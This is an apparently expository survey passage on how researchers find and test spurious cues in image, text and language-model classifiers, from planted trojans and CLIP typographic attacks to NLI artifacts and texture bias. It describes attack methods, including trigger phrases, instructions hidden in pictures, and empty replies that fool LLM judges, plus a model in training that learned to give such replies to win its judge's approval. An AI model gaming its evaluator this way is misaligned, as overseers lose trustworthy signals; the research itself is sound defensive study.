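Adding a cat to a picture of an envelope makes the network label it "carton", and adding a young child to a picture of a bicycle built for two makes it choose "tricycle". The researchers attribute both errors to biases in the training data, so these cues are spurious. Adding black and white birds makes the network more likely to choose "killer whale". This cue looks more like a shared property, because killer whales are also black and white.

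Other results are hard to interpret. The pictures selected for turning a redbone (a dog breed) into a vizsla variously contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. For Indian elephants, the method found African elephants, which the filter in step 3 had failed to remove and which revealed no unexpected cue.

### Planting a known cue

Nobody has a list of the cues an ordinary network relies on, so guesses about them can't be checked against one. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, created such a list by planting cues themselves. They fine-tuned a ResNet50 on data in which a small share of the pictures had a planted feature and a false label. The network learned 12 of these associations, known as trojans. It labeled pictures with a smiley sticker "bullfrog" 96% of the time and pictures given the texture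 of elephant skin "ice cream" every time. Real objects were less reliable triggers. The network labeled pictures containing a fork "cicada" 31% of the time.

The researchers used nine methods to generate or find pictures meant to reveal each trigger. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would have succeeded 12.5% of the time. SNAFUE and two versions of the generator method were among the best, but none of the nine led people to choose correctly more than half the time on average. No method worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture. People did best on average when they saw the results of all nine methods together, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

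Casper, Li and colleagues also tested 16 tools that mark which pixels of a picture influenced the network. Even with the advantage of pictures that already contained the trigger, most struggled to beat a simple program that marks edges.

The test was easier than real use, partly because people chose an explanation from a list instead of thinking of one, and partly because networks tend to learn planted associations especially strongly. However, the participants were members of the public, and a specialist who could run further experiments might do better. The result is a good reason not to trust a description of a patch until someone has tested it.

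### Retraining on the patches

Researchers can train a network on the patches that fool it. Casper and colleagues did this in the opening section's experiment with pairs of similar classes. Each training set had 1,024 images, half from each class, and half of the images carried an attack patch. Because these patches appeared in both classes, the network couldn't use the presence of a patch to tell the classes apart.

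Accuracy rose by an average of 42 percentage points, but the gain varied widely between attacks. It was 60 points for square patches, 32 for changes to a region and 33 for changes to the texture of a whole picture. If half the test images were clean, a network that could already tell clean lions from clean tigers would start near 50% and could gain no more than about 50 points. Because the gain for patches exceeds that limit, the figures may describe the attacked images alone.

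A harder test would be to make new patches against the retrained network, as an attacker would, but Casper and colleagues report no such test. Nguyen and colleagues found that retraining did not protect their digit classifiers from new fooling images.

### When a written word overrides the picture

CLIP can be fooled without any search for cues. It may label a photograph of a cat as a goose if the word "Goose" is written across it, as *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. Goh and colleagues described the effect in 2021, using handwritten labels on objects. A later test of 99 vision-language models found an average drop in accuracy of 26%, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of such attacks on household robots.

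The word "goose" looks nothing like a goose. It is best classed as a spurious cue, because CLIP learned from captioned pictures, and captions probably often repeat words that appear in the picture. A person would also notice the word but would understand that it doesn't turn a cat into a goose. The line between spurious and genuine cues is less clear for CLIP than for an ordinary classifier, since "goose" is a reasonable caption for a picture of the word "goose". *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) found that more specific captions, beginning with words such as "an image of", make CLIP less vulnerable to writing in the picture.

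Researchers choose the word, so they know the cue from the start and can look for the parts of the network that respond to it. CLIP's image encoder is often a vision transformer, which divides a picture into square tiles and keeps a list of numbers for each. Another list, the class token, gathers information from the tiles and becomes the summary that CLIP compares with captions. In every layer, several attention heads move information between the lists, and each head calculates how much to take from each tile.

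Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, first trained simple classifiers to read either the object or the written word from the class token after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually. Information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network, until the simple classifiers could identify the word more than 99% of the time. To find the heads responsible, the researchers added writing to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head a score:

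score = sum over photographs of (attention to tiles with writing / attention to all tiles)

Only a few heads scored far above the rest. The highest-scoring head in one network was also more active on ordinary photographs that contained a watermark or copyright notice, which suggests that it responds to writing in general.

Hufe and colleagues then switched off heads in order of their scores. They skipped any head whose removal didn't help against misleading words, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by a full percentage point. They switched off at most about a tenth of the heads in any network. To check cause and effect, they also adjusted these heads' attention to the tiles, and found that the attack grew stronger with more attention and weaker with less.

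Switching off the reading heads also worked in a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions. Written words cut its accuracy by up to 22%, and switching off the heads restored up to 19.3%. A network without these heads is a poor choice for tasks that require reading, such as recognising a product from its label.

Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around the defence. They argue that this isn't feasible because words can't be changed gradually, so an attacker can't calculate which way to adjust them. But an attacker could try different words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works. SPOOK placed its dots by the same kind of trial and error.

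### Splitting activity into features

A single head, or a single number in a network's activity, often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. This is a small network that rewrites a list of activity, x, as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁n₁ + f₂n₂ + f₃n₃ + … + b

Each n is the fixed direction of one feature, each f is how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction but also forces most f values to be zero, either by penalising their total or by keeping only the largest few. A person can look at the pictures that activate a feature most strongly and try to name the feature. Setting its f to zero removes the feature while leaving the others in place.

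Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, split CLIP's activity, recorded as 768 numbers, into 49,152 features. They selected the features that were more active in pictures with added words than in the same pictures without them, plus any that pointed in similar directions, for a total of 495 (about 1%). Setting these to zero raised accuracy on three collections of photographs with misleading words from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points.

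An older remedy, Defense-Prefix, did about as well, with accuracies of 73%, 66% and 83% on the three collections. It leaves the image encoder unchanged and adds a learned token before the class name in the caption. Because the two remedies act on different parts of CLIP, Joseph and colleagues were able to combine them, which raised accuracy on the third collection to 88%.

Liu and colleagues combined the two approaches by building a separate dictionary for each attention head. They identified the reading heads with two scores. The clarity score measures how similar the pictures that activate a feature are to one another. Pictures that activate a "cat" feature look alike, but those that activate a reading feature may share only some lettering, so heads with low clarity are probably reading heads. The text score measures how much a head's features depend on tiles where the researchers added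 writing. In the later layers, the two scores mostly identified the same heads.

The table gives the percentage of objects identified correctly, averaged over five sizes of CLIP. All the collections except the first contain misleading words.

| Remedy | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Synthetic words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
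| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, clarity score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, text score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |

The text score closes about four fifths of the gap between the synthetic collection and ordinary photographs, although the two contain different pictures. The advantage over earlier remedies is large on some collections but very small on PAINT, where Hufe and colleagues' own published results average 72.2%, higher than any result in the table. Liu and colleagues also tried suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong. For the clarity score, this reduced the accuracy drop on ordinary photographs from 1.0 to 0.2 points, but it also lowered accuracy on PAINT from 70.9% to 68.4%.

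Larger systems that answer questions about pictures often use CLIP as their image encoder, and they may read the individual tiles as well as the class token. Hufe and colleagues warn that writing could get past their defence through those tiles. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), however, reports substantial gains in answering questions after a similar intervention in the encoders of several such systems. Besides causing a system to mislabel objects, writing can replace the user's task with another, as researchers have done by hiding instructions in pictures (*QuISE*, 2026). Ignoring all writing would block some of these attacks, but the system could then no longer answer questions about the words on a road sign.

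### Looking for cues that nobody suspected

Sparse autoencoders can also help when the cue is unknown. Dreyer and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributes to a score by multiplying its strength by the rate at which the score changes with it:

contribution ≈ f × (change in score per unit of f)

Researchers recorded how much each feature contributed, on average, for genuine members of a class. They then looked for pictures of other things that CLIP confidently assigned to the class, and flagged any feature that contributed more than three standard deviations above its average. People inspected the flagged features and found more than 220 failures. Some came from writing or spurious cues, and others from ambiguous captions such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

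Dreyer and colleagues checked such a finding in a simple classifier they had trained to detect melanoma from CLIP's summaries of skin photographs. One influential feature seemed to respond to a red tint in the background and to count against melanoma. If so, adding red should make the classifier miss more melanomas and correctly clear more harmless lesions. With red added, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

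This is a cleaner test than pasting in a traffic light, because it changes little except the suspected cue and yields a separate prediction for each class. The researchers then retrained the classifier while randomly varying the strength of the red feature to make it an unreliable clue. After retraining, adding red lowered accuracy on melanomas by about 5 percentage points instead of 21. The feature still had some influence but counted in favour of melanoma, which may be medically reasonable if the redness belongs to the lesion itself.

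Most of the features are harder to interpret than this one. Dreyer and colleagues found that the pictures activating a typical feature had little visible in common, although features with stronger activity tended to be clearer. Researchers could easily miss a cue that the dictionary splits among many vague features.

Removing features also works less well for some cues than for written words. Joseph and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, a collection of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where CLIP tends to judge the bird by its background. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%, or to 36.6% when they accepted losses of up to 4 percentage points on the other combinations. In photographs of celebrities, suppressing blond hair as a clue to gender raised the lowest group's accuracy from 77.8% to 81.1%. A background could be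 harder to remove than a word because it is spread over the whole picture and may be mixed up with many other features.

Sometimes a remedy that uses the named features works little better than a simpler one. Further training on a particular task often makes CLIP worse at unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, used a sparse autoencoder to limit which features could change during this training. Average accuracy on four altered versions of ImageNet was 64.6%, compared with 59.1% after ordinary further training. But a plain penalty on any change in CLIP's activity, which requires no features, achieved 64.5%.

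## How are such cues found and checked in text classifiers?

Cues are often easier to name in text than in pictures. A cue may be a single word or the length of a sentence, and a simple program can check for it. Showing that a classifier uses the cue is harder.

Much of the research concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding what one sentence implies about another. The classifier receives a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses the label "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it might be true.

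### Labels that one sentence gives away

For two standard inference datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, online workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Although the correct label depends on the premise, the classifier chose it for 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

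The workers' habits probably explain this. A quick way to contradict a premise is to negate it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. "Sleeping" did too, because it contradicts almost any activity. For entailments, workers replaced specific words such as "dog" with general ones such as "animal", as an example in their instructions had done. For neutral hypotheses, they often added a purpose or a cause, which made the sentences longer.

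Most of these are spurious cues, case (b) in the opening section. A sentence containing "never" can follow perfectly well from a premise.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test pairs by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled them correctly. The best of three full classifiers, which saw both sentences, was 93.4% accurate on the SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such classifiers rely heavily on these cues. The gap doesn't prove this, though, because some of the pairs in the first group may also be easy to solve by comparing the two sentences, for example by knowing that a dog is an animal.

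*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also guess labels from the hypotheses alone when language models write them instead of workers. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the strongest signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only classifier were still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

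### When shared words pass for proof

Another cue lies in the relation between the two sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that classifiers assume entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. They illustrate the idea with two pairs:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Yes |
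| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | No |

In the second pair, every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, but the money moved in the opposite direction. The two premises also contain exactly the same words. One of the four classifiers in the study ignores word order, so it must give both pairs the same answer.

MultiNLI has too few counterexamples to teach a classifier that word overlap doesn't guarantee entailment. Among pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 where the premise entailed the hypothesis and 261 where it didn't. About half of those 261 had a negation in the premise that was missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier could handle these by learning negation as a second cue while still relying on overlap.

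McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. The hypothesis always consists of words from the premise, but follows from it in only half of the pairs. Four classifiers that had scored well on ordinary MultiNLI pairs almost always recognised the entailments in HANS, but most of their scores on the other half were below 10%, where guessing would give 50%.

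The best known of the four was BERT, a network that learns from a large amount of ordinary text before it is trained for a particular task. It got none of the pairs right when the subject and object were swapped, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It got 39% right on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". Other research had found that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, so the training data probably contributed more to these errors than the network's design did.

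HANS gives stronger evidence than the hypothesis-only test that a classifier uses a cue, because the cue suggests the wrong label. However, it works only for cues that somebody already suspects.

### Deleting words and adding them

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, needed no suspect. Their method, input reduction, resembles the deletion of pixels by Carter and colleagues. It gives each word an importance,

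importance = confidence with the word − confidence without it

and deletes the least important word, repeating this for as long as the prediction stays the same. In practice, they estimated the importance from the network's gradients, which is faster.

One network answered questions by picking out a phrase in a paragraph. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the network's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, the questions were reduced to 2.3 words and the SNLI hypotheses to 1.5. People's accuracy on SNLI entailments fell from 76% with the full hypothesis to 28% with the reduced one.

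Feng and colleagues shortened only the question, so the paragraph still included the information about what Tesla did with the money. The network's output may be just the most answer-like phrase when the question contains no useful information, so the result does not establish that "did" is the cue for the answer. A one-word question is also unlike anything in the training data, just as a few pixels on a grey background are unlike a photograph. The result is better evidence that the network's confidence stays high when words are missing than that it depends on the words that remain.

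Training the networks to give low-confidence predictions on reduced inputs helped somewhat. The shortest questions that still produced the same answer grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and the shortest hypotheses grew from 1.5 to 2.2. Accuracy on full inputs barely changed.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, added words instead. They looked for a short phrase that would push any input towards a chosen label:

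1. Put a filler such as "the the the" in front of a batch of inputs.
2. Use the gradient to estimate which replacement for each word would most reduce the loss for the chosen label.
3. Make the best replacements and repeat with other batches.

The phrase "zoning tapping fiennes" cut one classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. On SNLI, adding the single word "nobody" to the front of the hypothesis caused a classifier to label 99.43% of entailments as contradictions. The word "never" reduced three classifiers' accuracy on entailments to about 1% or less.

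These two words are weaker evidence than the figures make them seem, because putting a negation in front of a sentence may change its meaning. "Never a man is playing a guitar" is bad English, but a person might take it as a denial. "Tv" is a better test because it negates nothing. It is common in SNLI contradictions, presumably because watching television rules out whatever the premise describes. Adding it cut one classifier's accuracy on entailments from 89% to 1.5%.

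Wallace and colleagues had much less success getting contradictions misclassified, lowering accuracy on them by only 8 to 19 percentage points. They suspect that overlap between the premise and the hypothesis is the main cue for entailment, and putting the same word in front of every hypothesis can't increase its overlap with each premise.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that such ungrammatical phrases are easy to detect. This makes them less useful to attackers, but researchers can still use them to learn what a classifier responds to.

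### Proposing and testing cues automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, combined the search for cues with a test of whether a classifier uses them. They applied the procedure to MultiNLI as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads small batches of pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair.
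2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code does what the description promises, and GPT-4o corrects it if not. Removing duplicates reduces 625 proposals to 172.
3. A program runs every test on 5,000 pairs and keeps the patterns that go with a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking. The ten best go forward.
4. For each pattern, the program looks at pairs that contain it but have a different correct label, and checks whether the classifier chooses the associated label there unusually often.
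5. GPT-4o edits pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without knowing what it should be.
6. The classifier labels the original and the edited pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as confirmed if its removal lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant.

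The copy/paste check for images tests a suspected cue by adding it, whereas step 5 takes the cue away.

Step 3 measures association with the odds ratio. The example in the introduction to *UNMASK* is the word "never", with an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction. The detailed results give that figure to a list of 21 negations, including "never", "no", "not" and "don't". The published percentages correspond to about 158 of 500 contradictions containing one of these words, compared with 139 of 1,000 other pairs. The odds of contradiction are then 158 to 139 with a negation and 342 to 861 without one, so

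odds ratio = (158 / 139) / (342 / 861) = 2.86

This calculation describes only the data and does not involve a classifier. A careful reader who gave "never" no special weight would still correctly label those 158 pairs as contradictions. The reader's answers would show the same association with the word as those of a classifier that looked for "never" and ignored the premise.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, a network of similar design. The table shows how much the probability of the associated label fell, on average, when the edits removed the cue. These figures appear to be for BERT, since several are well above zero for cues that barely affected RoBERTa.

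| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Fall, in points | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| More than half of the shorter sentence's words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| More than 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
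| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in one sentence only | Contradiction | 5.58 | 8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | Yes | No |
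| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in one only | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | No | No |

The test confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Of the nine, three are versions of word overlap, five involve negations or absolute words, and one concerns length. Earlier researchers had found all three kinds, so the results are reassuring about the method but so far add little to what was known about these classifiers.

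The cue with the highest odds ratio was the only one that failed the test for both networks. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a network uses the cue. But the test used only 27 pairs, and the average fall of 7.4 points was larger than the falls for two of the confirmed cues. They estimate that a test of that size had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect that large.

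The cue with "is" in the premise and "no" in the hypothesis has an odds ratio of 5.39. BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same data, so both could have learned this association. Removing the cue from 78 pairs clearly affected BERT but showed no sign of affecting RoBERTa, so apparently only BERT used it.

### What else does an edit change?

If the edits alter more than the cue, one of the other alterations may have changed the prediction. One person checked 100 of the accepted edits, half from MultiNLI and half from a collection of online comments. The correct label was unchanged in 94 of them, and the cue had been removed in 98.

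An edit can pass both checks even though a reader would still see the cue. In the published example, the hypothesis states that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". In GPT-4o's version, the temples "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". The list of negations contains "can't" but not "cannot", so the code counts the negation as removed. The edit also removed two instances of "all" from the premise. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold everything else fixed. When a pair contains several of the cues, GPT-4o tries to remove them together, so the fall in probability is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes.

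In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured how misleading unintended changes in rewritten text can be when testing reward models, which score a language model's replies so that training can favour the better ones. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make the reviews begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the errors. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the edit, which could wrongly suggest that the reward model gives lower scores to reviews that begin with a vowel.

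Their remedy is to rewrite the text a second time to put the cue back, and to compare the two rewritten versions:

effect of the cue = score after two rewrites, with the cue − score after one rewrite, without it

When the review began with a vowel again, it still scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was correctly zero. The correction works if GPT-4o makes the same kinds of stray change in both directions and if those changes add a fixed amount to the score regardless of the rest of the text. The second condition may fail in a deep network, where the effect of one feature can depend on the others.

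*UNMASK* compares the original with a single edit, the same comparison that went wrong for the vowels. However, Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the procedure on two collections of film reviews, where it identified words such as "excellent" and "awful" as possible cues, with odds ratios averaging about 5. They had enough examples to test five cues in one collection and eight in the other, and confirmed none. The edits moved BERT's predictions by an average of only 0.3 and 0.7 percentage points, which is some evidence that rewriting by GPT-4o does not by itself shift a classifier much.

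Word overlap is harder to isolate by editing. Replacing an adjective in a review is a small change, but expressing an entailment without the premise's words takes a thorough paraphrase, which may alter other features too. A useful control would be to paraphrase the same pairs just as thoroughly while keeping the overlap.

### Would adding the cue fool the classifier?

A cue that lowers a classifier's confidence when removed won't necessarily fool the classifier when added. In the wasp program, removing the colour from a complete wasp cuts the confidence from 0.95 to 0.27, so the program rejects it. But an object with only a wasp's colour scores exactly 0.5, which isn't enough for the program to accept it.

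In the film reviews, removing "awful" had no effect, but GPT-4o had to keep the review negative, so other negative wording remained or took its place. Adding such a word could still matter a great deal. Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words from their search for trigger phrases because putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would have been too easy. The failure to confirm any cue therefore means that BERT didn't depend on those particular words, though they might still sway it.

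For word overlap, the removal test can be compared directly with accuracy on HANS. The three overlap cues had almost equally strong results on the removal test for BERT and RoBERTa. But on HANS examples where the hypothesis rearranged words from the premise and did not follow from it, RoBERTa answered correctly 80.5% of the time and BERT only 9.5%. The removal test didn't reveal this difference, probably because entailment is harder to recognise when it is expressed in different words, so removing the overlap makes even a good classifier less confident.

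Reber and colleagues note that the effect of removing a property can differ substantially from the effect of adding it. They calculate the two separately, the first from texts that originally had the property and the second from texts that lacked it.

Step 4 of *UNMASK* comes closer to testing the effect of adding a cue, since it uses pairs that contain the cue but whose correct label is not the one the cue suggests. All ten cues passed this step on both networks. But those pairs already contained the cue, and they may differ from other pairs in further ways. A fairer test would add the cue without changing the correct label. For example, "The man played all night" entails both "The man kept playing" and "The man never stopped playing". If a classifier treats "never" as a cue for contradiction, it should give the second hypothesis a higher probability of contradiction.

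### Retraining without the cues

The code from step 1 can also group the training pairs by label and by whether a cue is present. Retraining can then give more weight to rare combinations, such as an entailment with a negation. The most successful method on HANS did this while also training a small classifier on only the cues, so that the main network learned little from pairs the small classifier already got right.

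With this method, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by at most 1.2 percentage points. Always answering "entailment" would score 50%, so the original 52.4% is close to what a model would score by relying only on overlap. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose from 74.5% to 78.6%.

It is less clear how much of this depends on the elaborate search. Using a slightly less effective retraining method, Ravuru and Srivastava compared their cues with the ten words most strongly associated with the labels. Retraining with their cues brought BERT to 63.8% on HANS, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points over three runs. Retraining with the word list brought it to 60.5%, but they ran this only once.

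They also retrained classifiers that detect toxic online comments. Such classifiers tend to treat the mention of a group, such as Muslims or gay people, as a sign of toxicity. They measured accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, which were the toxic and non-toxic comments for each of eight identities. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised this accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study using the same approach with hand-labelled identities had reached 70.1%. GPT-4o had found terms for six of the eight identities without seeing those labels, but missed "male" and "female".

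One of the ten cues in the toxicity test was the presence of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "toxic" by about 67 points. Ravuru and Srivastava explain the film review results by saying that sentiment words are what the task measures. The same argument would make insults a genuine cue, since they are part of what makes a comment toxic. Their procedure can show that a classifier uses a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the classifier should use it.

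### Language models as judges

Language models that are larger and newer than BERT and RoBERTa now do much of this work. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that larger models also depend on spurious cues, specifically sentence structures associated with particular topics in the training data. The study did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are tentative because it could not confirm whether their training data contained the pattern.

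A language model becomes a classifier when developers ask it to mark answers as right or wrong. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used one as a judge to train another model. The model in training began to give very short replies such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them as correct. They then gave various judges a question, the correct answer and a reply with no content. The table shows the percentage of such replies that each of five of these judges accepted on a set of questions from many subjects.

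| Reply | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank space | 49.7 | 76.8 | 9.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| ":" | 49.2 | 77.2 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| "Thought process:" | 67.0 | 73.0 | 28.9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 70.5 | 59.8 | 23.8 | 2.2 | 4.1 |

"Thought process:" looks like a clear partial match, since it has only the opening of a worked solution. The blank space serves as a control, and Llama 3 accepted it as a judge more often than either phrase, so the phrases can't explain that judge's acceptances. It may have been responding to the correct answer in its instructions. For GPT-4o, the opening words seem to be a cue, since they raised acceptance from 9% to 29%.

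The two newest judges in the table, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, were rarely fooled on this collection, although o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time on another collection. Zhao and colleagues found that larger judges were often easier to fool. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help, but leaving the question out of the instructions helped considerably.

Retraining worked better here than for HANS. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. None of the replies used in the attacks was among them. On the questions in the table, the smaller of the two retrained judges accepted none of the empty replies, and the larger accepted at most 0.2%. On the other collection, the larger still accepted up to about 5%. The smaller judge agreed with people's marking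 about as well as the best of the others, so it had not simply learned to reject more replies.

Real replies mix content with style, which makes it harder to tell when a judge has gone wrong. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) had a language model add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness to replies, using Reber and colleagues' double rewriting method to limit unintended changes. They then compared the choices of four reward models and three language models with people's choices.

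A strong response to a cue isn't always a mistake, so it matters whether people respond the same way. The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually did too, and the two disagreed in only about 15% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. The three language models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering version in about 75% to 85% of cases, while people chose it about half the time.

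The training data may account for part of this. In a sample of the data behind the reward models, when only one of two replies contained jargon, people preferred that reply 54.4% of the time. When only one contained a list, they preferred it 65.5% of the time. Searching such data can suggest further cues. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first half of their procedure on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected replies, and found that the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7 for the preferred answer to mathematical questions. They did not test whether any reward model uses the phrase.

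An association in such data can also exaggerate a cue's influence. Reward models tend to score longer replies higher, but longer replies may also be better. When Reber and colleagues changed the length of replies by double rewriting, the effect was much smaller than the simple comparison had suggested.

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on pairs in which the reply with the added cue was labelled worse. Averaged over the five cues, the models' disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

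## Do image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape?

People can recognise a cat from a line drawing, which has a cat's outline but none of its fur. Image classifiers often do badly on such drawings. One influential explanation is that classifiers rely mainly on texture, the fine repeated pattern of a surface, while people rely on shape. Researchers have tested this by putting conflicting shape and texture cues in one picture and by removing one of the cues from ordinary pictures, and the two kinds of test have led to opposite conclusions.

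The dispute is mostly about convolutional networks, such as ResNet50 and AlexNet. These networks slide small filters across a picture to detect the same local pattern wherever it occurs.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one class with the texture of another in a single picture. They used style transfer, in which a program adjusts an image until its contours match one picture and its surface patterns match a second. ResNet50 labelled one of the results, a cat with the skin of an elephant, "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence.

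The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on a white background. The 48 textures were close-ups of surfaces such as fur, or of many similar objects side by side, such as bottles. The researchers used only source pictures that all four networks classified correctly. They made five pictures for each pairing of 16 shape categories with the same 16 texture categories, 1,280 in all, and excluded from the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture belonged to the same category. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

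The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| Receiver | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

In one control experiment, ten other people had to ignore the shape and name the texture, but they still showed a substantial preference for shape. In another, the texture filled only the object's silhouette and the background was white, and the networks then preferred texture less strongly.

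### Removing a cue instead

The second control anticipates an objection from Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives the texture class more of the picture. The transferred texture also brings colour and bits of contour with it. And the icons that people clicked on showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape. (The people who tried to name the texture used the same kind of icons, so that control doesn't answer this last point.)

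Burgert and colleagues also argued that a cue may win a conflict because it is salient, without being the one that a classifier needs for ordinary pictures. They therefore measured cue reliance, the accuracy that a receiver loses when a cue disappears. They took 800 photographs in the same 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet50 had classified with high confidence, and altered them in four ways:

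- To disrupt the overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose squares are only about 37 pixels wide.
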